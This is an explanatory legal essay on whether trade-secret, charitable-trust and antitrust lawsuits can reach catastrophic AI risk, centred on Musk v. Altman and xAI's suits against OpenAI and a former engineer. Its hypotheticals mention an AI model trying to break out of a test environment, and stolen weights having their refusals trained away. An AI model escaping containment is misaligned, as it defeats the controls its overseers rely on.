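# Can lawsuits over trade secrets and corporate duties address existential risk from AI?

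## What a court needs before it can weigh catastrophic AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It is one kind of catastrophic risk, which covers any very large harm from AI. People who worry about these outcomes sometimes look to the courts, but the best-known lawsuits between AI developers are about stolen trade secrets, broken charitable promises and unfair competition. On 30 April 2026, during the federal trial of *Musk v. Altman* in Oakland, California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). She added that a federal court might one day hold that trial.

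The plaintiff, Elon Musk, helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. He gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of betraying promises to keep it a nonprofit. Altman's side answered that Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), in 2023, wanted to hurt a competitor. Musk and Altman both said they had wanted OpenAI to develop advanced AI safely and for everyone's benefit, as ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) noted. Fear of AI was therefore part of the dispute throughout. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers granted that there are risks but did not think the trial was about them.

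### The relevance rule

Her reason is that in any lawsuit, a court considers a fact only if it bears on an element of a claim, on a defence or on a remedy. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable and that fact is "of consequence in determining the action". Expert testimony on AI danger will usually meet the first requirement, but the second keeps it out. Whether a fact is of consequence depends largely on what the plaintiff chooses to sue for when filing the case.

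A claim is a legal ground for suing, such as breach of contract or negligence. Its elements are the facts the plaintiff must prove, and failing to prove any one of them defeats the claim. A defence is a reason the defendant wins even if the plaintiff proves every element. A common defence is that the plaintiff sued too late. In May 2026 the Oakland jury found that Musk had done so, which ended his charity claims in that court. A remedy is what the court orders for a plaintiff who wins, usually money but sometimes an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it). Musk asked for damages and for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board, ABC News reported, but neither would in itself have set a safety standard for any AI model.

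Standing is the right of a particular person to bring a particular claim, and in US federal court it requires a concrete injury. Under the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, the injury must also be particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The plaintiff must trace it to the defendant's conduct and show that a favourable ruling would probably repair it. Fear of extinction fits these requirements badly, because almost everyone alive shares the risk and nobody can prove that the event is close. A widely shared risk doesn't rule out standing on its own. In 2007 Massachusetts won standing to challenge the federal government's inaction on climate change, largely because the state was losing its own coastline. A person who fears a future AI system can so far offer only a forecast of harm, not an existing loss like that one. Musk could at least name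 a sum of money he had given and a use of it he objected to.

Judges apply these tests long before a jury sits. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would satisfy every element of the claim. At summary judgment, which comes later, the judge asks whether the evidence leaves a real factual dispute for a trial. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's charity claim go to trial, although she called the evidence unclear, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. The two sides then turned to what the jury would see. A round of briefs that February covered AI safety among other topics, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

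### The same sentence under different claims

Take the sentence "this system could kill everyone", and suppose that a respected expert is ready to swear to it.

Whether an AI system is dangerous is irrelevant to a trade-secret claim. The plaintiff must prove that it had information that was valuable because it was secret, and that it took reasonable steps to protect it. It must also prove misappropriation, which means that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret by improper means, or knew that someone else had obtained it that way. The design of a system can be a trade secret whether the system is lethal or harmless. Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).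 Evidence about danger could not have made up for that missing proof.

Fear of AI is relevant background to a claim about a charity's purpose. Local News Matters described Musk's claim as one that OpenAI breached its duty to hold charitable assets for the purposes in its corporate charter. To decide whether OpenAI used the assets for something else, a court must know what the purpose was, and fear of AI was part of why the founders set OpenAI up. ABC News reported that Musk testified he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI and had wanted a counterpoint to Google.

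The claim requires showing that the founders feared catastrophe from AI and made promises because of that fear, but not that they were right. If donors fund a charity to watch for an asteroid, and astronomers later find that the asteroid will miss, the trustees still may not hand the money to private investors. Gonzalez Rogers drew the line roughly here. She warned lawyers off concerns that went beyond the alleged breach of OpenAI's charitable mission, and she excluded an expert's testimony on extinction. A jury that hears only that the founders were "concerned" may mistake the mission for marketing and so underrate the seriousness of breaking it. But admitting proof that the fear was correct would invite the defence to call its own experts, and the jury would then spend weeks on the future of computer science before considering what happened to the charity's assets.

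In a negligence claim the sentence is central. Negligence is careless conduct that injures somebody, and its elements are a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Whether a developer was careless depends on how likely the harm was and how bad it would be, set against the cost of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand wrote this down as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant who skips a precaution is careless if

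B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Put in some invented numbers. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss comes to $1 billion, so a developer that declined to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would have removed the risk has a hard time calling itself careful. Courts use the formula as a guide more than as a sum. Still, P and L are exactly what the AI experts disagree about, and in such a case the court would have to hear them. That would look a good deal like the trial Gonzalez Rogers said might come one day.

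The last element, damage, is the obstacle. A negligence plaintiff ordinarily has to show an injury that has already happened, and no plaintiff or court would remain after an extinction. A negligence suit therefore has to start from a smaller injury, such as a death or a wrecked business. The expert's sentence is then relevant only if it bears on how much care the developer owed to that victim. If the system hurt the victim by giving bad medical advice, a theory about how it might one day seize power could be as irrelevant as it was in the trade-secret case. The theory is much more closely connected to an injury the system caused by breaking out of a test environment.

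Danger can also become relevant at the remedy stage. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction normally weighs the public interest, so even a trade-secret plaintiff may then be able to raise the harm the technology might do to third parties, provided it already has a viable claim.

### Why developers sue under business law

Musk's filings show a plaintiff looking for claims that would fit. His *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), filed in August, led with promissory fraud and constructive fraud and also alleged racketeering, a federal claim for running an enterprise through a pattern of crimes. In November, xAI and former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis joined him in the *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024). Its 26 counts included self-dealing and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally in someone else's interest. At the trial in spring 2026, the jury had to consider only breach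 of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (a claim that a defendant has unfairly kept a benefit). Competition claims were left for a second phase, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case.

These branches of law all involve a plaintiff whom courts already recognise, an existing duty, and a loss that a judge can value in money. The owner of a trade secret can sue whoever took it. People who run a charity have a duty to use its assets for the purpose for which donors gave them. Directors owe duties to their company, and shareholders can sometimes sue them on its behalf. A business that loses customers because two other companies struck an exclusive deal can sue under competition (antitrust) law.

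The unfinished part of *Musk v. Altman* is of this last kind. According to Mondaq, Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft limited investors' freedom to fund OpenAI's rivals and tied up technology and computing power through exclusive arrangements. They allege injury to competition and to xAI's business. The legal theory would be the same if the companies made accounting software. Gonzalez Rogers has voiced doubts about it because she sees fierce competition in AI, but she asked for fuller argument before ruling.

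At the end of 2025, no US statute gave a private person the right to sue over existential risk as such. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, covers catastrophic risk, but only the state's attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. Legislatures kept working on AI bills through 2026, so anyone planning a suit would need to check whether a newer law has created a private right to sue.

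A drawback of using business law is that the person with the best claim is often a competitor, who has the money to sue but also an obvious reason to want the defendant to fail. Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that their client, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same business, and that people might not want the future of humanity in his hands either. A plaintiff's motive is not an element of a trade-secret or charity claim, so it doesn't defeat the claim, but it does make what the plaintiff says about humanity easier to discount.

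### The main cases

Of the leading competition and charity suits, only *Musk v. Altman* has visibly involved danger. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* gives the filing date of xAI's trade-secret suit, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports its final dismissal. The grounds come from OpenAI's own lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025). Infobae, TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* and Koenig's *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (2026) covered the Texas litigation. Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) covered a proposed class action, a suit that a few people bring on behalf of many.

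| Case | Court and filing date | Legal ground | Danger in the case | Status in December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. Altman*, No. 4:24-cv-04722 | Federal court, Oakland, California; 5 August 2024 | Charitable trust and unjust enrichment at trial; competition and false-advertising claims in a second phase | Founders' fears came in as background to OpenAI's purpose; the judge kept out extinction scenarios | Judge dismissed the charity claims in May 2026 as too late. Competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were pending at last report, with a court-appointed mediator | Musk; ABC News; NTD; Mondaq |
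| *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI*, No. 3:25-cv-08133 | Federal court, San Francisco; 24 September 2025 | Trade secrets and unfair competition | No part in the reported reasons for dismissal | Judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 without leave to amend | Daily Journal; Munger, Tolles & Olson; Bloomberg Law |
| X Corp. and xAI (now SpaceXAI) against Apple and OpenAI, No. 4:25-cv-00914 | Federal court, Fort Worth, Texas; 25 August 2025 | Antitrust: the plaintiffs say that building ChatGPT into Apple's devices shut out rival chatbots such as xAI's Grok | None in the reported claims | Apple left in September 2026 on confidential terms. OpenAI wants judgment without a trial, arguing that the deal is not exclusive; the plaintiffs say a jury must decide that. Jury trial due on 15 March 2027, for three or four days | Infobae; TheWrap; Koenig |
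| AI users' proposed class action against SpaceXAI and other leading AI platforms | Federal court in California; filed before mid-November 2026 | Antitrust: collaboration among the platforms | Not reported | Judge refused in November 2026 to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case | Mathur-Ashton |

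## Suing over stolen AI trade secrets

Of the business claims open to AI developers, trade-secret claims are the most closely related to a concern of safety researchers, the theft of a powerful model by people who would use it carelessly. When an engineer leaves with a developer's source code, the developer can sue the engineer, and sometimes the engineer's new employer, under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). California, home to most of the leading US developers, has a similar law, the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA).

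### The elements, and where danger could enter

A trade secret can be almost any financial, technical or scientific information. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must relate to a product or service in interstate commerce. The California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA) has no interstate requirement, and under it, it is up to the defendant to argue that the information was easy to find out.

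Training code easily meets the test of economic value if a competitor would pay for it, however dangerous the model is. A bad test result is a harder case. Suppose a developer claims as a trade secret an internal report that its model tried to break out of a test environment. Rivals might learn from the report what to avoid, which would give it economic value under the test. But if the report is worth hiding only because it would alarm customers and regulators, the developer is protecting its reputation, and a defendant could fairly argue that the statute doesn't cover that.

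A model's danger could also affect whether its owner's security measures count as reasonable. That depends on the circumstances, including how attractive the secret is to thieves, so an expert might testify that a model this dangerous needed tighter protection. Such testimony would help the defendant. OpenAI (2025) made an ordinary commercial version of this argument in its answer to xAI's complaint. It denied that xAI's protections met the industry standard and said that xAI had staff use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work.

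Acquiring a trade secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery, espionage or inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent invention are lawful. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is wrongful if the person obtained it improperly, or knew or should have known that it came from someone who had obtained it improperly or had a duty to keep it secret.

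An engineer who publishes a secret to warn the public has still disclosed it without consent. The DTSA gives immunity for certain confidential reports to officials and lawyers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of American case law that judges often consult, concern for public health or safety may excuse a disclosure. Neither protection would help a competitor that only wanted the code.

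### xAI against Xuechen Li

xAI first sued one of its own early engineers. Xuechen Li worked on the technology behind Grok, xAI's chatbot, and quit in the summer of 2025, three days after selling about $7 million of his shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI said that Li had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he took secrets and tried to cover his tracks. The complaint that Musk's company filed in the federal court for Northern California on 28 August is No. 3:25-cv-07292.

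On 1 August Li had signed a certificate stating that he had returned xAI's materials and deleted confidential information from his own systems. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reported that xAI called this statement knowingly false and claimed that the stolen material could save OpenAI and other competitors billions of dollars in research and years of engineering.

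If xAI can prove these allegations, its claim against Li is fairly simple. An employee who copies source code in breach of a confidentiality agreement has acquired it by improper means, even if nobody else sees it. The court soon issued a temporary injunction that barred Li from taking a job at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to Ars Technica's *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules, tossing lawsuit*.

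Li also faced an FBI investigation. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator whose comments appear in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*, said Li had to choose between answering questions in the civil case and staying silent. His answers could help prosecutors, but a civil jury, unlike a criminal one, may draw conclusions from silence. This was a problem for xAI, because Li was the person best placed to know whether any code had reached OpenAI, and he had good reason not to talk. The later rulings in OpenAI's favour did not decide the case against Li.

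### xAI against OpenAI

On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI too. It alleged that OpenAI had hired Li, another engineer named Jimmy Fraiture and a senior finance executive to get xAI's secrets (Brittain, 2025, *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*). xAI did not make Fraiture a defendant. It brought one claim under the DTSA and two under California law, for interference with its business prospects and for unfair competition.

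OpenAI filed its answer and its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) on 2 October. The two filings give only OpenAI's side, but they address xAI's original complaint paragraph by paragraph and show where OpenAI thought each allegation was insufficient.

| Person | What xAI said he took | Worked at OpenAI? | The gap, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Source code, copied to a personal cloud account and then to his laptop | No | No allegation that the code went from Li to OpenAI |
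| Jimmy Fraiture | Source code and other files, copied to a personal device by AirDrop | Yes, from 2 September 2025 | On xAI's own account he deleted the code before he started |
| Former senior finance executive | No files; he knew about xAI's data centres | Yes | No allegation that he took, disclosed or used anything |
| Five other former employees | No files | Yes | Same as for the finance executive |

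xAI relied heavily on timing. On 24 July an OpenAI recruiter told Li, through the messaging app Signal, that she was sending him a link, which xAI believed led to a cloud storage location. The next day, according to xAI, Li uploaded its source code to his personal cloud account. OpenAI offered him a job on 28 July. The same recruiter was talking to Fraiture, who got his offer on 29 July and, xAI said, copied code two days later. xAI also alleged that Li had disclosed secrets in an interview presentation on 13 July, that OpenAI was unsatisfied with it, and that the job offer came only after he had taken the code.

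OpenAI replied that the presentation never took place. It said the link led to a folder of documents on pay and benefits to which Li could not upload anything, and it included the recruiter's emails in its answer. OpenAI also said that the finance executive had no contact with it until several weeks after he left xAI, and that he left because he would not tolerate unlawful activity he saw there. No court has had to decide who is right, because the case never got past the motions to dismiss.

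xAI then amended its complaint. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, it added that Fraiture had joined an OpenAI team working on deployment technology similar to what he had copied, and that OpenAI knew or should have known that its new staff had kept xAI data. The article needs some care, since it also has Li going through OpenAI's onboarding, and he never worked there.

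Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* reported that, before a hearing in February 2026, Judge Rita Lin sent the parties her provisional view that the allegations about one worker did not support an inference that he had used xAI's information at OpenAI. She said that holding OpenAI liable on those allegations would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

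Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She found no facts indicating that OpenAI had induced the employees to steal, or that they had used stolen secrets while working there. The parties had argued at length over a text message in which the recruiter wrote "nw". xAI linked it to Li's upload, while OpenAI said it meant "no worries". Lin put the dispute in a footnote, Ars Technica reported, because even on xAI's reading the message did not show that OpenAI had asked for the files or opened them. The state-law claims also failed. OpenAI had argued that CUTSA displaces other California claims when they rest on the same facts as a trade-secret claim, so that a plaintiff can't relabel a weak trade-secret case as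 unfair competition.

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to try again, but xAI asked for six months to investigate. She refused on 9 March, saying xAI should have looked into the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new complaint relied on Li's job interviews, and Lin dismissed it too on 15 June (docket no. 110). She held that asking a recruit to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging him to steal, Bloomberg Law reported. She also held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. She called further amendment "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), and dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars xAI from filing the same claim again.

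A losing plaintiff in federal court ordinarily has 30 days from the judgment to appeal. On 20 July, the latest story on Law360's case page, *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), was still about the June dismissal. This is weak evidence that xAI did not appeal, so the docket is worth checking before relying on the ruling.

### From a copied file to a liable employer

Li allegedly took the code while OpenAI was recruiting him, so many people's first reaction to the ruling will be that OpenAI bore some responsibility. In a simpler case, an engineer copies his employer's code to his own laptop on Friday and starts work for a rival on Monday.

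An employee who takes a secret file to a new job on his laptop has probably misappropriated a trade secret. His new employer has not yet acquired it if nobody else at the company has the file.

If he then shows some of the code to his new colleagues, the company is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the code was a trade secret and that he had no right to share it. That knowledge is easy to prove if he hands over a folder marked with his old employer's name. But an interviewer who watches a candidate explain how he once sped up a training run may have no idea which parts are confidential. OpenAI pointed out that xAI had not said what was in Li's supposed presentation or who had watched it.

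The company can also be liable without any manager knowing. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, so if the engineer pastes the stolen code into the new company's product, the company may have to pay. But the engineer must be an employee, which rules out Li, and must use the code in his work. A plaintiff can sometimes show use indirectly. In *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* (2025), which was also before Lin, the former employees had allegedly kept the files, and the new company had quickly launched a product with functions similar to those of the stolen code. Lin let that claim go ahead. In its original complaint, xAI identified no such product and no file that Fraiture still had.

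The remaining theory is inducement. If the company told the engineer to take the code, it is liable for getting him to break his duty of secrecy, whether or not it ever received the code. Recruiters rarely put such instructions in writing, so plaintiffs have to infer them from circumstances. xAI pointed to the calls, the Signal messages and the large pay offers, but an honest recruiter also calls candidates and offers them a lot of money. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a federal complaint has had to allege facts that make wrongdoing plausible, and facts that fit guilt and innocence equally well aren't enough. OpenAI noted that xAI had itself offered Li and Fraiture millions of dollars to stay, which made it hard to present OpenAI's multimillion-dollar offers as payment for theft.

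Some states offer plaintiffs a shortcut called inevitable disclosure, the theory that a person who knows a secret can't help using it in a similar job. California's courts reject it. If they accepted it, a developer could keep its engineers from working for any competitor. That would amount to a non-compete agreement, which is void under California law.

The evidence was stronger in *Waymo v. Uber*. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to found a start-up, which Uber then bought. Uber had commissioned a forensic report on him and his colleagues before the purchase closed, and had agreed to cover certain legal claims against them over information from their old employer. This was evidence of what Uber itself knew, which Lin found missing in xAI's case. Uber settled in February 2018, during the trial,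 for shares worth about $245 million.

If OpenAI had received the code, the proof would be on OpenAI's servers, and xAI could normally demand it only in discovery, the stage at which each side can compel documents and testimony. A defendant that wins its motion to dismiss may never have to hand anything over, which can make it hard for plaintiffs to tell a careful thief from an innocent employer. I still wouldn't call the result unfair to xAI. After two rulings, it could not describe a transfer to OpenAI, even though it said it had Li's written admission and, according to OpenAI, also had access to his emails, which is more than most plaintiffs start with.

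Even a plaintiff who reaches discovery may struggle to prove that the defendant used the secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raised this as a question the court never reached. An expert can compare two pieces of source code for copied lines, but a stolen training method is harder to trace. It affects the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training, and nobody can tell from those numbers which method produced them. The plaintiff would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as logs of who opened which file or a sudden change in the defendant's experiments.

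### Safety in the filings

Catastrophic risk is not among the reported reasons for either dismissal. It is also absent from the headings of xAI's original complaint against OpenAI, which OpenAI reproduced in its answer. Those headings cover the rise of artificial intelligence, xAI's technology and how xAI protects it, and OpenAI's alleged poaching. OpenAI's defences included waiver, xAI's own misconduct and xAI's failure to limit its losses, but none concerned danger to the public. In reply to the complaint's introduction, OpenAI agreed that AI is among the most powerful tools humans have invented, but the rest of the sentence is about scientific discoveries and medical breakthroughs.

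When safety did come up, it was usually as background. OpenAI repeated its mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and it mentioned Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 when explaining why people were leaving xAI. But xAI also claimed some of its methods for making a model behave safely as trade secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden, its amended complaint listed "safety tuning protocols" among the secrets it accused a rival of trying to take.

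xAI had no reason to raise catastrophic risk, because danger is not an element of its claim, and doing so could have hurt it. A company that tells a judge its code would be catastrophic in the wrong hands invites the question of how an engineer was able to put it on his laptop, and whether xAI's are the right hands. xAI didn't treat the matter as an emergency either. By 2 October, OpenAI said, xAI had not asked for a temporary restraining order against it, despite the imminent danger that xAI claimed from the theft. That danger was commercial.

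### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The public interest figured more clearly in *United States v. Ding*, a criminal case over Google's secrets in the same federal court. From May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

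Prosecutors relied on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes. Theft of trade secrets requires that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. To prove espionage, prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China build computing infrastructure at an international level. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of each crime. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

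National security mattered in Ding's case because Congress had made benefit to a foreign government an element of the crime. The jury had to decide whom Ding meant to help, not whether Google's chips could contribute to a catastrophe or whether China's having them would be bad for the world. Congress could write a similar law about AI danger, for example by raising the penalty for stealing a model above some level of capability. Evidence about the model's capability would then be relevant for the same reason.

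A private company can't bring an espionage charge, and it lacks the government's investigative powers. Federal agents can get a warrant and search a suspect's devices before anyone files a charge. Lin would not give xAI even six months. A prosecutor is much better placed than a dangerous model's owner to deal with the threat of a hostile state stealing it. But the prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and needs a defendant who can be brought to court.

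### Does trade-secret protection make AI safer?

The argument that these lawsuits reduce existential risk starts from how easily a model can be copied. A developer may spend a billion dollars training a model and months teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who steals the weights can run them on other machines and train the refusals away at a small fraction of that cost, and nobody can recall the copy. Theft also shrinks the lead of whichever company is ahead. A developer that would spend six months on testing if it believed its rivals were two years behind may feel that it can't if it expects its methods to leak next week. If lawsuits deter theft, they help with both problems.

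Trade secret lawsuits seem likely to deter some people. Li had a career and several million dollars to lose, and an injunction kept him out of OpenAI within weeks. But by then, if xAI is right, the code was already on his laptop. Ding uploaded files for about a year, and Google's investigators did not question him until December 2023. In both cases legal action came after the copying, and a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to fear a civil suit in San Francisco. The requirement that companies take reasonable measures to protect their secrets gives them a legal reason to improve security, but courts require only ordinary commercial prudence, which is far less than stopping a state would take.

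The other weakness is that trade-secret law protects whatever the owner wants kept secret, and only for as long as the owner wants. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, the month it sued Li, and anyone could lawfully download them. A reckless developer's secrets get the same protection as a careful one's, and trade-secret law does not stop either developer from releasing a dangerous model.

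Critics of strong trade secret protection can point to its effect on people who change jobs. Engineers carry knowledge between companies, and the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston. A safety researcher who moves from a careful lab to a careless one may do more good there than any published paper, and lawsuits that name new hires could discourage such moves. OpenAI accused xAI of trying to intimidate its staff this way. OpenAI made that accusation as a litigant, but xAI's original complaint did name five people without saying, according to OpenAI, that they had taken anything.

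The problem is most acute for safety methods. If xAI's tuning protocols are trade secrets, a rival that got them from a former xAI engineer, knowing he had no right to share them, could be liable for using them to make its own model safer. The DTSA has no exception for safety uses. The rival could still develop the same methods independently or ask for a licence, and xAI could publish them at any time. Protection may even encourage some sharing, because a company can show a partner its methods under a confidentiality agreement and sue if the partner misuses them. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), predicting that without trade-secret law companies would hoard what they knew and spend more on guarding it.

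On balance, safety is a good reason to enforce trade secrets in model weights and source code, but a poor reason to enforce them in know-how. Hardly anyone outside a lab needs a full copy of its most dangerous model to make AI safer, so strict liability for people who take one would do little harm. But the world is probably better off if what researchers learn about testing and controlling models spreads. California law already comes close to drawing this line. A company can sue the person who took its files, but it can't stop a rival from hiring people for what they know. Under the DTSA, a judge also may not bar someone from a job merely because of what they know. A developer that wants its safety methods to spread can leave them off its list of trade secrets, without any change in the law.

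## Suing over an abandoned safety mission

Trade-secret law lets a company decide what its technology is for, but charity law holds an organisation to the purpose its founders wrote down, even after its leaders change their minds. Musk relied on this rule for his main claim against OpenAI. No other large suit between AI developers has come as close to treating a promise about safe AI as a legal duty.

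### How a mission becomes a duty

A company can usually revise a promise on its website to build AI safely, but a charity has less freedom to abandon its mission. In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), the California Supreme Court held that a purely charitable corporation holds all its assets in a charitable trust for the purposes in its articles of incorporation. A charitable trust is an arrangement in which one party holds property for the public's benefit.

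A charity can breach this duty even by doing good. In the 1970s the nuns who ran Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles leased it out and wanted to spend the rent on clinics. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeal court ruled against them because the corporation's articles committed it to running a hospital, regardless of whether clinics would have done more good.

OpenAI's equivalent is the certificate of incorporation it filed in Delaware in December 2015, which Musk quoted at length in the complaint he brought in a California state court on 29 February 2024. Under the certificate, OpenAI exists to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which "will benefit the public" and which OpenAI will seek to open-source (publish for anyone to use) "when applicable". Nobody is to profit privately, and all the corporation's property is "irrevocably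 dedicated" to these purposes. If OpenAI closes, any remaining property goes to another charity or to a government.

None of those clauses mentions safety, but the founders discussed it elsewhere. In June 2015 Altman emailed Musk a plan for the lab in which "safety should be a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In her January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the founders had agreed on this because they feared AI's potential. A draft charter that Altman sent Musk in 2018 also committed OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity. A plaintiff could therefore argue that technology which endangers the public doesn't "benefit" it, and use the emails and the charter to show what the founders meant. That reading is reasonable, but it gives a judge a much weaker basis for a ruling than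 a promise to stay a nonprofit.

In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate, removing the reference to open source and changing the company's purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Amending a charity's purpose doesn't normally free the assets it already has from the earlier purpose, and Musk had made most of his donations by then.

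Donors can also attach a narrower purpose to their own gifts. To decide whether a donor has done so, a California court looks for property, a charitable purpose, and a sign that the donor meant to create a trust. Musk once gave OpenAI some Teslas and named the four employees who should have them. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that those four employees got the cars. It was much harder to establish what purpose he had attached to the roughly $38 million he gave.

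### From a founding agreement to a charitable trust

Musk began with claims outside charity law. His state complaint alleged breach of contract, promissory estoppel (a claim for relying on a promise that fell short of a contract), breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, and demanded an accounting. He said OpenAI had breached a "Founding Agreement" to be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity and to publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. He devoted several pages to existential risk, including Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

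He also alleged that OpenAI had already built AGI. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) reported that he asked the court to determine whether GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, qualified as AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft would have no right to GPT-4 if it did.

Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI included its score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and a paper by Microsoft researchers that called it an early, "yet still incomplete", version of AGI. Exam results don't show that a system is highly autonomous, as OpenAI's definition of AGI requires, so the case looked weak. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had the authority to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk answered that the board appointed after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 lacked the expertise and independence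 to do so. Even if he had won the point, the court would have settled who could use GPT-4 without settling whether anyone could use it safely.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk withdrew it on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and no judge considered whether GPT-4 was an AGI. He sued again in federal court that August. His amended complaint in November included a claim for breach of charitable trust.

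At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a contract, according to *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025). Musk's lawyer said the relationship with Altman was "built on trust". The judge replied that it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake".

On 1 May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed about half of the claims she had chosen to consider first. Other claims dropped out of the case over the following year.

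| Claim | What happened before trial | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Judge dismissed it in May 2025 | Emails sent between 2015 and 2019 did not amount to a contract |
| Implied contract | Musk gave it up in October 2025 | He had to choose between this claim and unjust enrichment |
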